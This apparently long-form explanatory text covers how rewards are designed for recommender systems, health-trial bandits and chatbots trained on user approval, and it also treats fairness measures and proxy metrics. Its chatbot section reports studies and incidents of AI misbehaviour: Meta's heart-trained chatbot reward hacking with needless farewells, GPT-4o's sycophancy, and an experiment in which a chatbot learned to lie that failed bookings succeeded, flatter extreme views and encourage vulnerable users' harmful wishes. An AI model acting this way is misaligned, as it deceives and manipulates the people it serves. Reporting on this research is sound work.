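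*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends that designers test a program by its results at the 25th percentile of users as well as by the average. This can reveal the problem before a trial starts, but the program will still act to increase whatever its reward measures.

### A reward that has to last the whole trial

X changed its ranking weights several times in the autumn of 2026. A clinical trial has no such freedom. Researchers with funding from the US National Institutes of Health must register the design in advance, including any learning program. If they changed the reward halfway through, nobody could say exactly which treatment the trial had tested. The 2022 guidelines call such decisions a "one-way door" and give several pieces of advice for making them:

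- Choose a reward that will reliably arrive before each update, even if a better measure exists that often comes late.
- Test the program in many simulated versions of the trial, including ones where people differ widely or respond less over time.
- Never let the chance of sending a message reach 0 or 1, so that researchers can later compare what happened with and without one.
- Prefer a simple program if there is little time or money to test and monitor a complicated one.

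A trial with a fixed design also needs to plan for breakdowns in advance. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule for each participant's remaining days. When the learning program went down in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and in January 2024, affecting 24, their phones used the last schedule they had received. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each message by the equivalent of a coin toss. Staff also checked whether the program was sending an unreasonable number of messages, and it never did.

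These plans protect a trial from software faults but not from a poor choice of reward or timing. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, accept this and treat each trial as preparation for the next. Oralytics now predicts brushing times in a new randomised trial, but participants in the first trial kept getting messages at the times they had given when they joined.

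## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Companies that run chatbots seldom learn whether an answer helped the user. They do see what the user did next, such as tapping a thumbs-up, leaving a heart, asking for a different answer or continuing the conversation. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all used such responses as rewards.

### From a heart to a reward model

A chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning. The program writes replies to many messages, each reply gets a score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. When each score covers a single reply, this is a contextual bandit, with the conversation so far as the context and the reply as the action.

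People cannot score every reply that training produces, so engineers build a reward model, a second program that predicts how a person would have scored it. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the reward model on the judgments of paid raters, who follow the company's guidelines. To use the public's reactions instead, engineers take three steps:

- They collect real conversations and label each reply 1 if the user reacted in the chosen way, such as by leaving a heart, and 0 if not.
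- They train the reward model to estimate the probability of a 1 from the reply and the conversation before it.
- They use that probability as a reward, often alongside other reward models with their own weights.

A predicted heart is used here in the same way as a predicted like in a feed's value model. But a feed can only rank existing posts, while a chatbot can produce any text, so there are far more ways for training to produce replies that score well for the wrong reason.

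### Companions trained to keep people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) compared several of these rewards on Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They argue that social chatbots should be optimised mainly to be engaging and entertaining. Their language model was tiny by today's standards, but they followed new users for 30 days, long enough to measure retention.

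One reward model treated a reply as a success if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. If that number is two, the last two replies in a conversation count as failures and all earlier ones as successes. Another treated a reply as a success unless the user pressed the button to get a different reply. A third required both conditions. For each user message, the app drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest predicted chance of success. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

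| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No request for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three rewards increased user retention, but the smallest increase came from the reward that lengthened conversations most. A user who asks for a different reply is clearly dissatisfied with the first one, whereas people keep talking for many reasons. A reward for length also counts a reply as a failure if the user then leaves to go to bed or meet a friend.

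Star ratings helped less. A reward model trained to predict them had no clear effect on conversation length, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and return more often are enjoying themselves. They measured app use but not wellbeing, so the results cannot show whether the extra conversation benefited people.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

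*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on the hearts that users can leave by pressing and holding a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. To give the reward model enough examples, the team built a set of one million replies in which 10% had hearts. The finished reward model scores a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time.

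The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their rewards gave to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3, as scored by reward models trained on raters' judgments. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
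|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The 28% gain is much clearer than the smaller one, which has a published margin of error from less than 1% to about 19%. That margin is calculated as if every message were independent, although one person sends many.

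The paper says that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but its figures show that both got somewhat worse. The helpfulness score has no natural unit, but if it keeps the scale of the method that produced it, a gap of 0.25 between two replies means raters would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for equally good replies. On safety, people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect.

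Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate replies, so it could do little to make the chatbot more truthful.

The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which Han and colleagues identify as reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. In some conversations, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to someone whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

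Chai's reward for conversation length has the opposite bias, because it penalises whatever the chatbot writes just before the user leaves. Neither reward measures whether the user got what they needed.

The team suggests counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. In the experiment, each reward model scored replies to its own set of messages, so a needless goodbye could earn a high heart score without a penalty for being unhelpful.

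Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose "heart emoji ratio" on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That may only mean that people who like the chatbot both leave hearts and return. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect could be tiny. If the ratio is the share of the chatbot's messages that get a heart, 10 percentage points is 100 times the usual rate, and the aggressive version raised that rate by only 0.028 points. The same relationship would then imply an increase of about 0.02% in the odds.

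### Different answers for vulnerable users

Averages like Meta's can hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test whether training on approval could produce such harm. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones.

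| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | The pleasant experience that followed | Leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
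| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. That is implausible for therapy-like conversations, since many people value honest advice, so the researchers also tried populations in which only some users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and kept giving everyone else appropriate answers.

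Suppose that 2 out of 100 conversations are with vulnerable users, who reward only encouragement, and that everyone else rewards only sound advice. A chatbot would earn 2 thumbs-up by encouraging everyone, 98 by giving everyone sound advice, and the most, 100, by giving each person the answer they will reward. The chatbot was able to tell the users apart because the conversation included a description of the person. The result did not depend on the description calling anyone gullible.

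This kind of harm is hard to detect when only 2% of users are vulnerable, because the other 98% get good answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users and the original. The researchers also let a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users write private notes before answering. In these notes, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the user, although such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

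Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The second was to use another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

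The users were language models told what to like, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would win approval. The researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic because the risky choice always turned out pleasantly. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist and can be recognized from the conversation. It doesn't show how common they are among real users or how often real chatbots exploit them.

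### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

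Adding a reward can have this effect even if the weights on the other rewards don't change. In Meta's aggressive version, the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed the same, but their combined share of the total weight fell from 100% to 77%. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights used for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for that model.

The account also does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update changed how the model used memory and newer data as well, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes two OpenAI staff members. One wrote that the system message, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, had unintended effects. The other said that the company "didn't bake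 in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

The update passed OpenAI's automated pre-launch tests, none of which checked specifically for sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead, a decision it later called wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that this version, which staff called HH, had competed with several others. Their New York Times report is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and its selection, and a test based on approval was unlikely to expose a model that pleased people too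 much.

Selecting versions in this way could favour sycophancy even without a thumbs-up reward in training. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, replacing the worst learners with copies of the best similarly restored a hidden incentive. Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

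OpenAI said it would change its testing in several ways:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each launch.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a launch even if users in a trial liked the model.
- Hands-on testers' impressions would count for more.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

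The second change matters most, because the warning about HH existed before the launch and lost to the usage figures.

### Heavy use, dependence and wellbeing

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied ChatGPT's effects on emotional wellbeing before the HH episode. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, using the voice mode made no difference, though researchers had suspected it of encouraging attachment. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

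This doesn't show that heavy use caused the poor outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a chatbot rewarded for time spent or messages sent would receive the highest reward for these heavy users, despite their poor outcomes.

OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been unwell without a chatbot, so these figures don't measure the harm it caused. The New York Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the consequences can be serious, but not how often a chatbot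 is responsible.

Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Not all of these people would reward a harmful answer, but the figure makes the 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues seem more plausible.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

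A direct test of the rewards would randomly assign people to chatbots trained in different ways, then measure their mood and dependence weeks later. Chai and Meta randomly assigned people this way but measured engagement, retention and hearts. The study with MIT measured people's mental and social outcomes but did not compare rewards.

### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But people can also return out of habit or attachment, and the HH version of ChatGPT did well on daily returns.

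In a later memo, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Altman also wanted OpenAI to lead LM Arena, a public ranking in which users choose the better of two answers. Tangermann interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The quoted words could also mean something more modest, such as using thumbs-down ratings to find mistakes.

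In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to give its chatbot a character that is exceptionally helpful but also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Anthropic says that it uses the document in training and that the chatbot's answers may not always live up to it. Han and colleagues at Meta are more open to rewarding chatbots for being used, and name retention, engagement and trust as signals to explore next.

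Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, note that OpenAI and Google have put adverts in their AI products while Anthropic has not. In their mathematical model, an answer without adverts earns money later, because it keeps people coming back until some of them subscribe. A company that sells only subscriptions therefore also has a reason to value retention.

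Outsiders can check some of these statements by using the products. They can test whether a chatbot praises a bad idea, tries to prolong a conversation or suggests breaks during long sessions, as ChatGPT has since August 2025. They cannot tell from its answers how much weight a thumbs-up had in training or which metrics the company used to decide on a launch. The goal of 5% more daily users became public because employees spoke to reporters.

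### Users or paid raters

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users' reactions. Raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect the priorities of the people who use the chatbot. Someone who tried the chatbot's recipe knows whether it worked, while a rater can only guess. Users' reactions are also free, come from a far larger group, and keep arriving as people find new uses for the chatbot.

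A heart on a single reply gives less information than a rater's choice between two replies to the same message, but the loss can be small. In a test on public data, a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting people's preferences than one trained on pairwise comparisons.

The drawbacks are more serious. Users give hearts to only one message in 1,000, so the reward mostly reflects which people give hearts and what mood they are in when they do. Users may also reward an answer before its consequences appear, or without knowing what the chatbot did, as in the simulated bookings. And a chatbot can adapt to the particular user whose approval it will receive. When a rater judges the reply instead, the chatbot usually has no information about that rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common, as Williams and colleagues point out. They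 cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on raters' judgments led language models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

A company can also use people's reactions to check a chatbot without training on them. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in randomised tests on users. A low score is therefore a useful warning before release that a new version will get fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score this way only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Keeping reactions out of training protects users less if staff then release whichever version people like best, as OpenAI did with HH.

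## Whose welfare a reward counts

A chatbot can learn to exploit a vulnerable 2% of its users while serving everyone else well, and a health app can raise average steps by helping only keen walkers. Both can happen because a learning program normally maximises the sum of its rewards, and the sum can be the same whether the benefits are shared widely or go to a few people. Many sums also give some people more weight than others. For example, someone who opens an app 20 times a day produces 20 times as many rewards as someone who opens it once.

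### Three ways to combine benefits

Suppose a site has to choose one feed for 100 people and can measure each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten of them find some content in feed A distressing. Feed B leaves that content out, which makes it slightly duller for the other 90.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of the 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Benefit to each of the 10 | 1 | 6 |
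| Sum | 910 | 870 |
| Nash welfare | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Benefit to the worst-off group | 1 | 6 |

Choosing A over B gives 90 people 1 extra point each and costs ten people 5 points each, so A has the higher sum. B is better for the worst-off group, and it also has the higher Nash social welfare. To calculate this measure, multiply the benefits of all n people and take the nth root:

$$N = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n}$$

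The result is the geometric mean, so doubling someone's points counts the same whether they rise from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10. The logarithm of steps in HeartSteps also gives equal weight to equal proportional increases.

The rules differ in how much the 90 may lose to help the ten. Under the sum, B ranks higher only if each of the 90 loses less than 0.56 points. Under Nash welfare, each can lose up to 1.8 points. Under the worst-off rule, each can lose almost 9 points, because B ranks higher as long as everyone has more than 1 point.

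A designer can also choose a rule in between. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the power mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

which is the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest value as p becomes very negative.

One advantage of Nash welfare is that doubling all of one person's scores never changes which option wins, so it doesn't matter if some people use the scale more generously than others. But the winner can depend on where the scale starts. If the same benefits were scored from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, A would win with a Nash welfare of 18.8 to B's 18.7. Few survey scales have a natural zero, and the formula doesn't work if anyone's score is negative.

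If the program can tell the two groups apart, it can show A to the 90 and B to the ten, which is best under all three rules. The choice of rule therefore matters most when everyone must get the same thing, such as a default setting, or when the program knows too little about some people. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* that giving every user equal weight in training works well overall but can serve people with niche tastes less well. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings brought substantial gains over a bestseller list but helped some people more than others.

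### Who bears the cost of exploration

In a clinical trial, each round of a bandit is a different person. Patients who arrive early bear most of the cost of finding out which drug works, and later patients get most of the benefit. Ordinary regret measures the total loss, however unequally it falls on them. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose Nash regret instead:

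$$\text{Nash regret} = \mu^{*} - \left(m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_T\right)^{1/T}$$

Here μ* is the average benefit of the best action, each m is the benefit that one person could expect before the program chose their action, and T is the number of people.

Suppose 100 patients arrive one at a time, and one drug has an average benefit of 0.8 and the other 0.1. In one trial, the first ten patients get the weaker drug. In another, a coin toss decides which drug each of the first 20 patients gets, so about ten get the weaker one. In both trials, everyone else gets the better drug.

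| | First 10 get the weaker drug | Coin toss for the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret per patient | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nash regret | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Nash regret from the drugs patients actually got | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The coin toss lowers Nash regret because the formula uses each patient's expected outcome before the toss, and all 20 had an equal chance of getting the better drug. About ten of them still get the weaker one. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, argues that a trial happens only once, so the measure should reflect what happened to its patients. The last row uses this stricter version, and the coin toss no longer helps.

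Ordinary exploration methods can do extremely badly on either version. A common one, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each action's estimated benefit and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an action gets more trials, regardless of how often the action has worked. Barman and colleagues apply UCB to one action that always works and one that almost never does. With 1,000 people, at least seven get the nearly useless action. Ordinary regret is about 0.01, while Nash regret is at least 0.999 out of a possible 1.

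Their own method starts by choosing at random, so that everyone has an equal chance of the best action. It then uses a bonus that is smaller for actions with low estimates, so few people get an action that has already done badly. With k actions, its Nash regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log T}{T}}$$

which roughly halves when the number of people quadruples. Hardly any improvement on this is possible. Nash regret is never lower than ordinary regret, and no method can guarantee an ordinary regret that shrinks faster than √(k/T).

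With ten actions and a million people, the method's simplest version chooses at random for about the first 124,000 people. They share the risk of random choices equally, but people who arrive later don't face it. The inequality is smaller in an app that the same people open every day, because someone who gets poor suggestions in the first week can benefit later from what the program learned.

Ghosh proves a bound of about the same size for the stricter measure, but has to assume that every action has some benefit. The program can't discover that an action is worthless without trying it, and giving a worthless action to even one person makes the whole product zero. Taken literally, the product would therefore let one person's bad outcome outweigh any benefit to everyone else.

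### A limit on harm to the most exposed

A designer can also keep the sum and add a limit on harm, as Singh, Halpern and colleagues did in *Building healthy recommendation sequences for everyone* (2020). According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their reinforcement learning program maximises positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risks. It limits this exposure using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of cases, such as the most exposed 5% of users.

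In an invented example, 95 of a feed's 100 users see one unhealthy video a week and the other five see 40. A second feed shows every user four a week. The first feed has the lower average, 2.95 videos compared with 4, so it would more easily meet a limit on the average. But a CVaR limit of 10 on the average among the most exposed 5% of users would allow only the second feed, because that group sees 40 videos on the first and 4 on the second. Counting exposure over a whole sequence of recommendations matters because one such video may be harmless while 40 are not. A bandit that scores each recommendation separately has no running total to limit.

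Acharya and colleagues point out that CVaR needs no group labels, unlike two other methods of protecting poorly served users, which also struggle with people who belong to several groups. But the people with the most exposure aren't always the ones who suffer most, since a few videos about dieting could do more harm to someone with an eating disorder than dozens do to someone else. People can also look elsewhere for what a platform stops showing them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models this possibility and finds that the best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether users' tastes respond to what they see.

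Even within one group, an average can hide harm to some members. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define harm for each individual by comparing what happens with what would have happened under a baseline action. Uğurel and Yabe propose a similar test for suggested outings. Their system suggests an outing only if the probability that the person will gain or break even reaches a threshold. Suppose an outing has a 70% chance of bringing 5 units of benefit and a 30% chance of bringing 8 units of harm. Its average benefit is 1.1 units, so a system that maximised the sum would suggest it, but a system with an 80% threshold would not.

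The threshold does not account for the size of a possible loss, so an outing with a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10% chance of losing 100 would pass. Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers.

### The case for the plain sum

Someone who didn't know which of the 100 people they would be could expect 9.1 points from feed A and 8.7 from feed B, which is a serious argument for A. A critic could reply that a cautious person would give up 0.4 points to avoid a one-in-ten chance of ending up with only 1. But if the points already measure how much each outcome matters to a person, the critic would be counting the same concern twice. Similarly, if the first extra steps do the most for health, that is enough to justify the logarithm in HeartSteps without appealing to fairness. A designer who has measured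 benefit on the right scale may be able to add it up across people without further adjustment.

The sum is also easier to defend when different people lose each time. Suppose the site makes ten choices like the one between A and B, and a different ten people are the unlucky group in each. Each person ends up with 91 points if the site always picks A and 87 if it always picks B, so everyone is better off with A. If the same ten people are unlucky every time, they each end up with 10 points under A and 60 under B. The case for protecting the people who lose is therefore strongest when the losses from successive changes fall on the same people, which a designer can check.

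Protecting the worst-off also leaves other people with less. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested a CVaR limit in a program that recommends adverts, and the limit improved the worst results but lowered the average. The reward was clicks, so the experiment shows that such limits can work as intended but doesn't show that they made any user better off.

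*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a test of a cautious recommendation method on the MovieLens film ratings. A recommended film is worth its star rating minus 3, and making no recommendation is worth 0. The method cut critical errors by 75% and average utility by 15%. That loss of utility may be too large if the errors are bad films, but reasonable if they are posts that could worsen someone's illness.

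Small groups are hard to measure accurately. If people vary equally in both groups, the margin of error for the average of a group of ten people is three times as wide as for a group of 90. A program that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group would therefore react to chance more often.

### Creators who respond to the reward

All of these rules combine benefits to users. Creators are usually outside the reward, although it affects what they make. In their model, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator choose how much quality q and how many tricks g, such as clickbait, to put into one item. One of their examples has simple formulas:

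- The item's engagement is q + g.
- The user's benefit is q − g/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort.
- The creator's cost is q + γg, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.
- The creator gains 1 if the platform shows the item to the user.

Users refuse any item that would leave them worse off, so the platform shows the most engaging item they would accept. If t and α are both 1, an item with no quality can contain one unit of clickbait tricks before the user refuses it. Each further unit of tricks requires another unit of quality. Creators who want more engagement raise both, so the highest-quality items also contain the most tricks.

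With two creators and one type of user, the model's formulas give these averages:

| How the platform ranks | Quality of the item shown | User's benefit | Each creator's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ranking by engagement lowers quality when tricks cost something, because creators spend on tricks what they could have spent on quality. In the second row, even a creator who spends the full value of reaching the user can afford a quality of only one-third. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all users are alike, the average quality people consume falls steadily as tricks become more expensive. Ranking by quality leads to higher quality unless tricks are free.

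They conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier. Users might not gain from this, however. In the table, moving from the second row to the first raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67, but the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to zero because the extra tricks cancel out the extra quality. When users are alike and an item made without effort has some value to them, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than selecting items at random, since random selection gives nobody a reason to add tricks.

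The results change when users differ in their tolerance for tricks. If there are many distinct types of user, each creator aims at one small audience and has little reason to invest in quality. With ten types, average quality can fall to 0.1 or less even when tricks are free, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. But in a version of the model based on watch time, engagement ranking can beat random choice with two types of user who are not too different.

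With enough types of user, ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform could easily miss this if it experiments on a small group of users, because that hardly changes what creators post. For a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement by definition, so the experiment could favour it even if ranking by quality would get more engagement once creators adapted.

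Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected. They used the tweet author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. They found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feeds. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may mean only that angry tweets attract more likes.

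The model's quality ranking is also idealized, because no platform can observe quality directly. A real platform would have to use a quality score, and creators would adapt to the score too.

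## How designers choose a reward and test it before launch

Designers have to guess which measurable responses come closest to real benefit and then test the guess. Netflix, for example, wants members to be satisfied enough to keep their subscriptions. But Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call it impractical to train a program on retention alone. Like return visits at Pinterest, renewals come late and are hard to trace to particular recommendations. Netflix therefore uses a proxy, which its staff choose in a cycle they call reward engineering:

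- They form a hypothesis about which behaviour shows lasting satisfaction.
- They write a proxy reward, a formula that scores each recommendation by what the member did with it.
- They train a contextual bandit on past data to maximise that score.
- They run an A/B test, which randomly assigns members to the new policy or the current one.

If the test goes badly, they revise the formula and start again.

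Suppose staff think finishing a series is better evidence of satisfaction than starting it. They might award 1 point for a start, 3 for finishing and 2 for a thumbs-up. A member may take weeks to finish, though, and a program that waits that long will be bad at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing responses. If a member has watched one episode and a model gives a 40% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up, the reward for now is 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.4 points. The estimate improves as the member watches more. The predictions let staff state the reward in simple terms, though they add no new information because they use only what members have already done.

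### When a short-run proxy is valid

Statisticians call a stand-in for a delayed outcome a surrogate. The idea is common in medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, from 15 online platforms and four universities, about using surrogates. A surrogate learned from ordinary usage data gives the right answer only under strict conditions:

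- The change affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogate.
- No unmeasured cause, such as how much free time people have, drives both.
- The relationship in the old data still holds for the new change.

An invented example shows what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose one extra visit a week raises the chance that someone still uses an app next year by 2 percentage points. New notifications bring one extra visit a week, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 2 points. But the notifications also annoy people, which lowers the chance by 3 points without reducing visits in the meantime, so the true effect is a loss of 1 point. Facebook saw a similar conflict when it limited notifications to relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

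The second condition is also hard to meet. In a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music service, researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from ordinary usage data. Several statistical methods gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. The workshop participants therefore preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, although few platforms have run enough long experiments.

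*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses 554 A/B tests to score possible proxies for a long-term measure. A proxy scores well if it often shows a significant change in the same direction as the long-term measure. But chance can make a proxy look better than it is, because if one group happens to contain more keen users, both measures will rise in that group. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) also finds that the proxies most sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting long-term changes.

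The best surrogate is often an early measurement of the outcome itself. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured at 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the early estimates identified as few as 65% of the changes worth launching. Both figures can be true because few changes are worth launching. If 20 of 200 changes are good and the early estimates identify 13 of them with no false alarms, they agree with the long-run results in 193 cases, or 96.5%.

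### Spotify's score for podcasts

Spotify built its podcast proxy around the listening habits that it aims to form. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, score a podcast that someone has never heard as

$$\text{Score} = P \times (1 + D)$$

where P is the chance that the person listens if Spotify recommends it, and D is the number of days in the following two months on which they would then return to it. A podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.2. One with a 5% chance and nine return days scores 0.5, although a system that predicted only first listens would rank it lower.

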